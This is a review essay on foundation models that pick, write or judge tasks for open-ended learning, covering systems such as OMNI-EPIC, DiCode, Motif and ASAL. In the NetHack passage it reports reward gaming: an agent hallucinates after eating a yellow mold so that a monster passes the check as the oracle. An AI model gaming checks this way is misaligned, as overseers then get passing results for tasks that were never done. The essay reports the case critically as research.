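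In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but it couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, finding the coffee machine, and slicing the potato with the knife. For the slicing task, the program checked that the agent had seen the potato, then the knife, and then that the potato was in slices. Each new task went onto a list, and learning progress determined how often the agent practised it.

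Over 10 runs of a million steps each, the agent typically learned 13 tasks this way. It learned 2 when it used learning progress to choose from a list of randomly generated tasks, and none when it practised random tasks with equal probability.

The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. The random generator combined up to ten conditions and rejected only the impossible ones, such as carrying the fridge. One of its tasks was to pick up the butter knife and put down the soap bottle, then put the butter knife on the side table and put down the fork, then put further utensils into a pot and a microwave. An agent that met each condition 80% of the time would complete a chain of ten only about 11% of the time. Learning progress helps little when almost none of the tasks are learnable. GPT-4's tasks may have worked better because they were short, whether or not they were interesting. Separating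 the two explanations would require a version in which GPT-4 suggested learnable tasks without regard to interest, or one with random tasks of only one or two conditions.

The totals also count different tasks for different methods. In Crafter, every method was tested on the same list, but in the kitchen Zhang and colleagues scored each method on the tasks it had practised. Finding the coffee machine and completing a ten-step chain each count as one task. The experiment still shows that a language model can keep supplying a novice agent with tasks the agent can learn, which a random generator couldn't do.

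### How OMNI-EPIC works

The kitchen itself never changed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed this limit by having the language model write the surroundings as well. (EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code".) The system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a task at random from an archive of everything tried so far and retrieves the most similar tasks, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed. Three tasks written by the researchers start the archive off: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.
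2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these examples and describes a new task. The prompt asks for a task that is learnable and also interesting, meaning novel, useful according to humans, or creative or surprising.
3. The same model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the world and defines the reward, the end of an attempt and what counts as success. If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and can try again, up to five times.
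4. A different model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers whether it is interesting. If the answer is no, the system discards the task.
5. A simulated R2D2, the robot from Star Wars, practises the task for two million steps. It can move forward or backward, turn, jump or do nothing. It starts from the policy for the most similar task that it has already learned.
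6. A success detector, which is a function written by a language model, checks whether the robot did what the description asks. After a failure, the model can revise the environment for another attempt. The task then enters the archive as learned or failed.

The check in step 4 is there because the task generator sees only a few archived tasks at a time. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. However, the bar is low, since a task passes if it meets any one of five criteria, such as being fun to watch or not being too easy.

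OMNI measures learning progress, but OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to guess what the robot could learn next, based on examples of the robot's successes and failures. Faldor and colleagues leave measuring learning progress to future work. OMNI-EPIC therefore lacks OMNI's defence against noise, and a task the robot completes by luck could enter the archive as learned.

### A chain of bridges

One series of tasks shows how the archive is supposed to work. The robot learned to cross a bridge with two-metre gaps, which was in the starting set. It also learned task 1, a bridge of five segments that rise and fall by a metre every two seconds, each slightly out of step with the one before it. The model then combined the two in task 4, a bridge with moving segments and gaps between them. The robot started from the policy it had learned on task 1 and succeeded.

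OMNI's prompts labelled recombinations of known tasks boring, but OMNI-EPIC's main example of progress is a recombination. The difference is defensible here because jumping a gap onto a moving segment takes timing that neither earlier bridge required.

Failures influence later tasks too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After the robot failed to get through randomly placed obstacles, the model wrote an easier course. Faldor and colleagues say this course has fewer obstacles, but in the code the number drops only from ten to nine. It probably matters more that the obstacles now stand in a regular grid and that, according to the new description, hitting one no longer ends the attempt.

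### Two hundred tasks without a robot

Training takes about an hour per task on two GPUs, so Faldor and colleagues skipped it in their longest run. They ran the system for 200 iterations and assumed that the robot would have learned every task.

The later tasks were very different from the three starting ones. Nothing in the starting tasks moves by itself, but many of the later ones have moving platforms, levers or moving targets. One region of the archive contains tasks about kicking balls, and others contain tasks about delivering objects or travelling over difficult ground. The robot's tasks include playing dodgeball against five automatic launchers, searching a two-storey building for a missing person, and sorting 15 pieces of debris on a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator.

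The task descriptions are more detailed than the simulated worlds. In the code for the construction site, the bulldozer is a yellow box and the excavator is a sphere moving in a circle. The robot can't grasp anything, so touching a piece of debris counts as picking it up. No robot attempted the task, and a robot with six actions might never have managed it. The run is good evidence that a language model can think of varied tasks, but not that a learner would benefit from them.

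In one cluster, every task is to fetch something and bring it back. The setting changes from outdoors to connected rooms to two floors joined by a ramp, which could well teach a robot something. But Faldor and colleagues also count the number of objects and the time limit (three minutes or five) among the notable differences, even though changing the number of objects was what made a task boring in Crafter.

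### Five runs with a robot

Faldor and colleagues also ran the system five times with real training. In the run they describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. Since this second check removed only one of the 23 tasks, nearly all the selection in this run must have happened earlier, when Claude 3 Opus chose which tasks to write.

Practice on earlier tasks helped the robot learn later ones. When Faldor and colleagues trained a robot from scratch on each generated task, with the same number of steps, the median share of tasks learned fell from 63% to 37%. The tasks therefore build on one another to some extent.

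Asking the model for novel tasks did not always prevent near-duplicates. In task 18, the robot must push a two-metre cube into a target zone on a 50-metre platform. In task 19, it must push a cube of the same size and weight into a zone of the same radius in a 50-metre arena. The robot starts from a fixed position in one task and a random position in the other, and the rewards differ slightly. The model may have generated task 19 as a retry of task 18, but the skill it adds is only a trivial variation.

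The success check for task 19 also mistakenly measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's, so a robot passes if it rolls into the zone and leaves the cube behind. Similarly, in task 25 the robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall, but it passes as soon as it touches any part of the wall.

Every count of learned tasks depends on these checks, so it matters how common such errors are. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed the described task. Their judgments agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. Models newer than those available in 2024 would presumably write better checks. The participants did not judge whether the tasks were interesting, so the study is not evidence that the model can tell which tasks are interesting.

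### Does asking for interesting tasks make a difference?

To find out which parts of the system matter, Faldor and colleagues compared it with two reduced versions. One has no archive, so the model can't see earlier tasks. The other keeps the archive, but its prompt no longer asks for interesting tasks, and it skips the second check, which judges whether a task is interesting. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", although it doesn't measure learning progress either.

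They first compared how varied each version's tasks were. They used a language model to turn each task's description and code into a list of numbers, projected these lists onto two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the cells that contained at least one task. In long runs without training, the full system filled more cells than either reduced version at every grid size they tried.

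Faldor and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but each version ran only three times. With three runs on each side, an exact version of the test they used can't give a value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were not always significant, which they attribute to the length of the runs. The full system probably does produce more varied tasks, which is not very surprising when its prompt asks for novelty. But a filled cell shows only that a task is unlike the others, and OMNI was supposed to improve on that kind of measure.

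The second comparison is meant to measure progress. An older measure, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), counts a task if it was neither too easy nor too hard when the system created it and the system eventually solved it. Trivial variations can meet both conditions, so Faldor and colleagues created ANNECS-OMNI, which also requires a foundation model to judge the task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, and its score was still rising when the runs ended.

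This measure is circular. The full system trains only on tasks that a foundation model has judged interesting, and ANNECS-OMNI then uses a foundation model to judge the same tasks by much the same criterion. No learned task failed the third condition, so the full system's scores on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical. Faldor and colleagues take this to mean that everything the robot learned was interesting. It could equally mean that foundation models agree with one another, and the measure would not detect a blind spot they shared.

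The full system also did significantly better on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a model to judge interest, so its lead doesn't depend on the circular condition. Asking for interesting tasks led to more solved tasks of suitable difficulty. Finding out whether those tasks were more worthwhile would take a judge from outside the system, such as a group of people or a test the model didn't help write.

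The comparison also understates how much human judgment the system uses, because a language model still writes the tasks in the version that doesn't ask for interesting ones. A model trained on human text about games, sports and chores is unlikely to produce thousands of nearly identical silverware arrangements, even without that request. The experiment measures what the explicit request adds when the model's output already reflects human judgment. The kitchen experiment had the opposite problem, since its random generator reflected no such judgment but also didn't account for what was feasible.

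Requests for learnable tasks seem to matter even more. Faldor and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for interesting tasks without mentioning what the robot could learn, and the robot learned none of them, compared with 16 in the main run. The new prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder to learn. When the model saw no examples of failed tasks, it kept proposing tasks similar to those that had failed, and the robot learned 7. When it saw randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones, the robot learned 5. Each result seems to come from a single run, but the drops are large.

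### Is the model repeating what it has read?

A task may be new to the robot and still be a copy of something in the model's training data. Faldor and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they report searching online for the generated environments and finding none. They also argue that copied environments would still be useful for open-ended learning. They suggest that a model conditioned on a growing archive of discoveries might move well beyond the human data it began with, but they leave this for others to study.

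The first point is fair, since a robot can learn as well from a copied obstacle course as from an original one. The online search is weaker evidence. It could find an exact copy, but the tasks look like new arrangements of familiar ideas, since dodgeball, football and search-and-rescue are well-known activities and the prompt suggests drawing on real-world tasks and video games. That may be plenty for 200 iterations, but it is much less clear that it would be enough for 200,000, particularly if language models tend to produce similar text.

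### Later systems

Several later systems also have a model set the tasks, but they give more weight to learnability than to interest. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a partial exception, a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. Google's Gemini model proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation, and the report suggests that Gemini could also favour interesting ones. Gemini then scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that the researchers adjusted to match human preferences on a small set of examples. A year earlier, Faldor and colleagues had found such models too inaccurate for this job. In a game that the agent had not trained on, its scores rose steadily until they passed 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set. The researchers used a fixed set to study improvement separately from task invention, so the result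 is not evidence about the invented tasks.

In systems for training language models to reason, a model often sets problems for itself or for a copy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both proposes and solves problems. The proposer gets the most reward for problems that the solver gets right some of the time, so the reward is similar to the learnability score p × (1 − p). Another system in the survey, Multi-Agent Evolve, adds a judge that rates the quality of questions with no checkable answer.

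*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) is the strongest test of invented tasks. Two of its three authors had worked on OMNI-EPIC. Their system, DiCode, trains an agent for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in which each skill depends on many earlier ones. A language model writes practice levels as code and can change the starting equipment, the rules and the goal. For example, a level could start the agent next to a finished workshop so that the agent can practise making iron armour without first gathering everything it needs.

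DiCode builds each new level from an old one, its parent. A level qualifies as a parent if the agent completes it at least half the time but completes every level already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. The agent can therefore handle the parent, but the next step has so far been too big. Among qualifying levels, DiCode favours those with a high learnability score. A language model reads the parent's description and the agent's recent results, then writes a level of intermediate difficulty, but no model judges whether a level is interesting.

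At first, the agent ignored the levels' goals and collected the easy rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating, so the model couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent wasn't attempting. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice what the agent had recently been earning in the full game.

The agent was tested on 1,024 Craftax worlds it had never seen. The language model didn't write these worlds or score the results, so the test avoids the circularity of ANNECS-OMNI.

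| Version | Average score in Craftax |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent level picked at random | 46.44 |
| Mid-sized language model | 45.88 |
| Small language model | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training in the game, with no practice levels | 41.59 |
| Model has no information about the agent | 41.12 |

DiCode beat ordinary training, the strongest baseline without a language model, by 17%. The gains were larger on difficult skills. The agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no baseline did. Picking parents at random lowered the average score by only two points, but success against the gnome warrior fell below 1%.

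The most informative result is in the last row of the table, where a language model that knew the game but had no information about the agent did no better than having no practice levels at all. The model's general knowledge of what makes a good challenge helped only when it could also see what the agent was able to do. The comparison with rival methods is harder to interpret, because those that used a curriculum could choose only between different maps, while DiCode could also give the agent equipment and make the rules easier. The "goals only" row suggests that this freedom accounts for most of the gain.

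DiCode does not need a judge of interest because the designers of Craftax have decided what is worth doing. Every practice level serves that fixed game, so a level is pointless if it doesn't improve play there. An open-ended learner has no fixed game to measure against. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the learnability score works poorly on levels decided by luck, and they suggest adding learning progress to correct for this. They leave open how to tell a useful stepping stone from a distraction, which OMNI had asked the language model to judge.

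## Where else can a model's sense of interest steer a search?

OMNI and its successors use a foundation model to sort or write tasks, but other kinds of search also need a sense of interest. A program exploring a maze has to choose which room to return to, and a program running thousands of simulations has to pick out the few worth a look. A model trained on human data can guide such searches in three ways. It can give a verdict by rating something the search has already found, as OMNI's filter does. It can set a goal by proposing something to try, as OMNI-EPIC does. It can also supply a representation by turning images or text into lists of numbers, and an ordinary novelty search then uses the distances between them. In this last case, the model doesn't judge what is interesting, and its training affects only which differences count as large.

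### Picbreeder, where people did the choosing

Before any of these systems, people did the choosing on Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of slightly mutated offspring. Each image came from a small neural network that computes a colour for every point, and the mutations changed the network rather than the pixels. Visitors published more than 10,000 images, and others could continue breeding from them. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that there was no target image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) credits this lack of a single objective with keeping the site open-ended.

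Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding images from one that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this surprise gave him the idea for novelty search. Searching for such images directly works badly. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* reports that Picbreeder's own algorithm could not rediscover the site's skull or butterfly when researchers set them as targets.

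Novelty search kept Picbreeder's lack of a goal but removed the people who judged which new images were worth breeding from. The later systems try to recover that judgment from a model trained on human data.

### Verdicts on places to explore

Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for games with rare rewards, keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached. It picks one, resets the simulator to that point, takes random actions from there, and archives whatever is new. Hand-written rules determine which situations to return to and which count as new. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one rule checked whether the agent had reached a new location or held more keys than before.

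*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced these rules with GPT-4. The model picks the most promising situation in the archive, chooses which actions to try from there, and judges whether each result is "interestingly new". The prompt defines this as a result that is new and either bears on the task or may lead to other discoveries. The agent always has a set task, so the model's judgements are partly about what will help to complete it.

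The clearest result comes from Coin Collector, a text game in which the player searches a maze for a coin. The new method won 22 of 25 games, while the four methods it was compared with won none, according to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* However, it may have succeeded more by keeping track of rooms than by judging what was interesting. GPT-4 kept choosing rooms with unexplored exits and removing rooms whose exits it had used up. Lu and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a textbook procedure that needs no sense of interest.

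Their tests of the separate parts are more informative. They replaced GPT-4 in each of its three jobs with a crude substitute and measured success in an arithmetic puzzle, a BabyAI task and a text-based cooking game.

| Version | Game of 24 (arithmetic) | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 does all three jobs | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of situation to return to | 96% | 48% | 76% |
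| Every situation goes into the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three substitutes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Only the first two jobs removed, choosing where to return and what to keep, call for a sense of interest. In BabyAI, choosing where to return at random cut wins from 21 to 12 out of 25 games, which is unlikely to be luck. The drop from 23 to 19 in the cooking game could well be chance. The largest losses came from choosing actions at random, so GPT-4's skill at choosing moves explains much of the lead over classic Go-Explore. Classic Go-Explore also normally gets millions of steps, while the BabyAI runs allowed only 250.

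### Verdicts turned into a reward

Querying a large model at every step is slow and expensive. In 2023, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, in *Motif* (2023), avoided this by collecting verdicts in advance and training a reward from them. They used NetHack, the dungeon game, which displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The language model Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and chose the better one, or neither. A small network then learned a score r for each message that fits the choices:

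probability of preferring a to b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If opening a door has a score of 2 and bumping into a wall has a score of 0, the model should prefer the door about 88% of the time. The agent's reward for a message is then

reward = r(message) / N(message)^β

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and β sets how fast the reward shrinks. Messages that score below a threshold earn nothing. If β were 1, the tenth door would be worth a tenth of the first. The language model never sees this count, so the preference comes from human text but the pressure towards novelty still comes from a simple statistic. Klissarov and colleagues added the count partly to stop the agent from fixating on objects that it could do nothing with.

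An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Klissarov and colleagues think the reward helps because it comes early. The language model's preferences reflect that opening a door often leads to a discovery, so the agent is rewarded before it makes one.

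The result is better evidence about good play than about interest, because the usual prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, and the messages came from games played by agents that had trained on the score. A prompt without these hints still worked, but less well. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents, so a current model would probably do better still.

In one task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both the Motif reward and a reward for finding the oracle succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It killed a yellow mold, ate it, began to hallucinate, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which the game's check accepted. An agent trained on the oracle reward alone did not learn this trick. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt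 without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle.

### Goals from a language model

A model that judges an agent's discoveries can only choose from what the agent has already come across. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) instead used a model to suggest what to try next. Their method, ELLM, describes the agent's surroundings to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and prompts it to suggest goals. A second, smaller model compares a caption of the agent's latest action with each goal. The agent gets a reward if the two are similar enough, but only once per goal in each episode.

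The test used a version of Crafter with extra actions that make little sense, such as eating a zombie. Without any reward from the game, the ELLM agent completed about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, while agents that sought novelty completed fewer than 3. One of those novelty agents got a reward for achieving any goal that could be put into words, sensible or not, with an exact check of success. The choice of goals therefore explained the difference, since describing them in language wasn't enough by itself. An agent rewarded only for sensible goals from the game's true list completed 9 achievements.

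ELLM's weakness is that the model can leave out important goals. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the agent had no incentive to make one, even though later tools depend on it. OMNI's filter doesn't have this problem because it only reweights a list that already contains the pickaxe. Systems that invent tasks, such as OMNI-EPIC and DiCode, have since gone further than ELLM by writing the environment as well as the goal. They also show the model what the agent has achieved so far, which Du and colleagues had suggested as a way to find missing goals.

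### Distances in CLIP's space

For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley had to choose a measure of difference to suit each domain. A foundation model can provide one that works for anything that can be shown as an image. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, produces embeddings (lists of numbers) for both images and text. Training on captioned images from the internet moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so two images end up far apart if people would describe them differently. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

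This might help, for example, with a screen of static. Two frames of black-and-white static differ in about half their pixels, so comparing pixels makes every frame look new. But a person would caption both frames "static", and nothing in CLIP's training rewards telling them apart. Their embeddings should therefore be close together, leaving little novelty to reward after the first few frames. A learner that used this measure could stop watching static without having to estimate noise.

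The idea began with agents in games. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam et al., 2022) measured novelty with models trained on captioned images and found that this improved exploration in simulated 3D worlds. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus et al., 2022) gave an agent a reward equal to the distance between the CLIP embeddings of consecutive views, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state. In a grid world of rooms, keys and doors, this reward beat, on most tasks, a method that learns its own representation.

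One of their tests had a noisy television, a ball that changes colour whenever the agent takes a certain action. Without the ball, the CLIP agent needed about 7 million frames to learn the task and its rival 15 million. With the ball, they needed 19 and 20 million, so CLIP's speed advantage nearly disappeared. This makes sense, because people mention colour in captions, so CLIP registers the change when a ball turns from red to blue. A television that switched between random photographs would presumably be even worse. CLIP's space can hide noise that people would describe in the same words, but not randomness that produces recognisably different scenes.

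### Searching for lifelike simulations

The largest use of this kind of novelty so far is in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computer simulations. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, introduced a method called ASAL. One version looks for simulations that match a text prompt, and another collects a set of simulations that look as different from one another as possible. A third looks for a single simulation that keeps producing new sights. It gives each simulation the score

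score = average over times T of [ greatest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame ]

A lower score is better. From the third frame on, a pattern that blinks between two states exactly repeats an earlier frame, so its similarity is 1, the worst possible value.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to cellular automata, grids in which every cell is alive or dead. A rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and the number of living cells among its eight neighbours. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 cases with two possible outcomes each, or 2^18 = 262,144 rules, few enough to try them all. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known rule, which has fascinated hobbyists and scientists since 1970, ranked in the top 5%. This is reassuring, but the check is coarse because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

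They also searched for novelty in raw pixels, which produced a rule that settled into a small region of CLIP's space. The rule chosen with CLIP kept moving, even further than the Game of Life. This fits the argument about static, but the comparison is partly circular because they used CLIP both to choose the rule that kept moving and to measure the result.

A different comparison suggests that captions may not be essential. Kumar and colleagues collected diverse simulations with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and the results looked to them only slightly less varied than those from CLIP. Both looked much better than a collection based on pixels. Training on a large and varied set of pictures may therefore account for most of the improvement over pixels, but the researchers judged this by eye.

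Other systems have since built on ASAL. *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025) lets users type prompts and uses CLIP to measure how well a simulated swarm matches them.

### What CLIP's space leaves out

An embedding space that treats all static as alike can also miss differences that matter. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found plainly different images that CLIP barely separates by searching large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists nine kinds of detail that CLIP often misreads, including orientation, number and position, and reduces these errors with further training. CLIP also has trouble matching properties to objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues mathematically that CLIP cannot reliably tell a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. In a simulation,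 a creature that turned around or swapped colours with its neighbour might therefore count as hardly new.

Some things that interest scientists don't show up in a picture's overall appearance. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) checked which of the same 262,144 rules support patterns that copy themselves, and found practically no correlation with ASAL's scores (−0.002). Many of the self-copying rules look repetitive, so they score badly, even though self-replication is central to artificial life. The opposite error is also possible. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026), which also measures novelty with CLIP, notes that an image in an empty part of the space is unusual but not necessarily valuable.

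### Adding goals to the space

Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, combined CLIP's space with goals from a second model. In their method, ASAL++, Google's Gemma-3 watches a video of the current simulation and writes a prompt for the next stage of evolution. ASAL then searches for a simulation that matches the prompt, starting from the last one. The simulations are in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life. Baid and colleagues turned ASAL's score around so that higher is better:

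open-endedness at time T = 1 − greatest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame

The experiment ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts, such as "a caterpillar". When each round aimed only at the newest prompt, the average score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 from the first round to the last. When each round had to match all the prompts so far, the score rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, which is no clear change.

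The larger gain is real but modest. Average scores were about 0.05, so a typical frame still had a similarity of about 0.95 to some earlier frame. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that CLIP can rate visibly different images as roughly this similar, so the score may miss much of what changes. Seven of the nine runs improved and two got worse. The last round also built on seven earlier rounds of searching, so without a plain ASAL run of the same total length, it is hard to tell how much the new prompts contributed.

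Gemma-3's proposals also had a narrow range. After "a pepperoni pizza" it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence", and Baid and colleagues noticed a general drift towards biology. In a run that began with "a flower", it used the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. This was a small version of Gemma-3, so a larger model might do better.

### Models in place of Picbreeder's visitors

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder's algorithm and replaced the site's human visitors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can process images. They let it choose parents from 15 images at a time, publish a result after 20 generations, and rate earlier images and continue breeding from them. Each run had 2,000 sessions. They then compared the resulting images with those that people had bred on the original site.

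They measured how well the images matched 1,824 everyday objects, how widely the images spread in an image embedding space, and how widely their captions spread in a text embedding space. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Who chose the images | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
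| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini's choices produced images that were far more recognisable than those from random choice, and nearly as recognisable as those from people's choices. But they added almost no variety. The archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like and fishbone-like shapes, and the model kept choosing the same few images to breed from. People made bigger leaps. One human line of descent ran from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a similar line from Gemini went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament before reaching the car.

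Earle and colleagues tried to weaken these habits by adding a different personality to the prompt for each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000. Variety rose close to the human level, and caption variety slightly exceeded it. However, 10% to 20% of the images in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that no person could interpret. Gemini also wrote the captions, and Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns work like adversarial images, which cause a model to recognise things that people can't see. If so, the patterns scored as novel because Gemini kept describing them in new ways, whereas a person might have described them all as static.

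## Do language models find the same mathematics interesting as people do?

The Picbreeder experiment compared whole archives of images, so it can't show how often a model and a person would agree about a single item. Mathematics allows a more direct comparison. It has endless true statements, most of them pointless, so mathematicians constantly have to decide which problems are worth working on and which results are worth mentioning, and many of those decisions are on record.

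Two studies have compared how interesting people and language models find mathematics. In one, people rated contest problems. The other used the theorems that mathematicians single out in libraries and papers as evidence of what they value.

### Rating contest problems

For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated 10 problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. In the instructions, the researchers left the meaning of "interesting" up to the participants and asked people to take part only if they liked maths problems. Twelve language models from five families, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, received nearly the same instructions and rated each problem 20 times.

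Of the 18 problems, eight came from American school contests and eight were variants that the researchers made by changing a detail. One problem, for example, was to find the tenth number when counting backward from 100 by 7s, and its variant was to find the fifth. The last two were controls: a harder algebra problem and "What is 28 + 13?", which served to catch careless raters.

Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings of each problem and compared the averages using R², the square of the correlation. It is 0 when two sets of ratings have no linear relationship and 1 when one set predicts the other perfectly. For interest, R² between a model and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, R² between the halves was 0.72 on average. The best models therefore predicted the average person's rating about as well as other people did.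 (The 0.78 doesn't mean that a model outdid people, because half a sample gives noisier averages than the full sample with which the researchers compared the models.)

This is good agreement, but the test was easy. A rater can get some of that agreement just by finding 28 + 13 duller than a geometry problem. The numbers are also imprecise because there were only 18 problems. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.53 to 0.87, which covers most of the range of the models. The variants resemble the trivial variations that trap a novelty seeker, but a single R² over all the problems mixes the small differences between a problem and its variant with much larger ones.

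### Is it interest or difficulty?

Mishra and colleagues also calculated how closely each person's interest in a problem followed its difficulty. The average R² was 0.47, so people often found a hard problem dull or an easy one appealing. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, R² was about 0.9 or higher, with o3 at 0.96. Only two of the twelve models were below 0.80. Noise may explain part of the gap, since ten ratings from one person are noisier than averages over a model's repeated answers, but the gap is probably too large for noise to explain all of it.

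The four reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought about the contest problems they rated as interesting, as one would expect if their ratings mostly reflected difficulty. This pattern disappeared on harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

A judge that rates harder problems as more interesting could still do well on the 18 problems, where the easiest ones were probably also the dullest. It would be much less useful to an open-ended learner, which can already estimate difficulty from its own success rate. In Crafter, collecting nine pieces of wood is harder than collecting two but no more worthwhile, and the language model was used to make that distinction.

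### Differences between people

Averages don't show how much raters disagree, so Mishra and colleagues also compared the spread of the ratings using the Wasserstein distance. Here, this is the average number of points each rating in one set would have to move to turn that set into the other. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. Both averages are 50, but two of the model's ratings would have to move by 30 points, so the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20.

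The distance between two halves of the human sample was 9.5. The models' distances from the human sample ranged from 12.4 to 21.9, with GPT-5 and o3 near the high end. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, was the closest match, but much of that closeness seems to come from randomness in its answers. Its distance was 12.4 at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, and 19.0 at a lower one.

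Pooling several models worked better. The combined ratings of three Mistral models and o3 were at a distance of 9.07 from the human ratings, about as close as people were to each other. Mishra and colleagues had picked this pool as the best of thousands of combinations, but when they chose pools on some problems and tested them on others, the distance was still about 9.1.

Models' ratings may vary as much as people's but for different reasons, so the researchers surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 Olympiad about 11 things that might make a problem interesting, such as a surprising result or an elegant solution. For every item, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two of the options for each item. Again, only two Mistral models came close to the human spread.

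Each contestant also rated four past Olympiad problems, but most problems had only one or two raters, too few to compare with a model's ratings. The survey therefore doesn't show whether models and talented young mathematicians like the same problems.

A filter that needs only one judgment per task can work without this diversity, but the lack of it may do more harm to a search that branches in many directions, as it did to Gemini's Picbreeder archives until each session had its own personality.

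### Problems written by models

In systems such as OMNI-EPIC, a model judges tasks that a model wrote. The closest part of the study by Mishra and colleagues is a small pilot. They asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 for 30 interesting contest problems each, then removed 12 that made no sense or had no answer, all of them by Mistral 7B. Thirty new raters judged 24 of the remaining problems, with 15 raters per problem, without knowing that a model had written them.

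People liked some of these problems a lot. The favourite, which was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions, scored 82.6 on average. The least popular scored 43.5. Each of the three models' problems averaged between 59 and 63.

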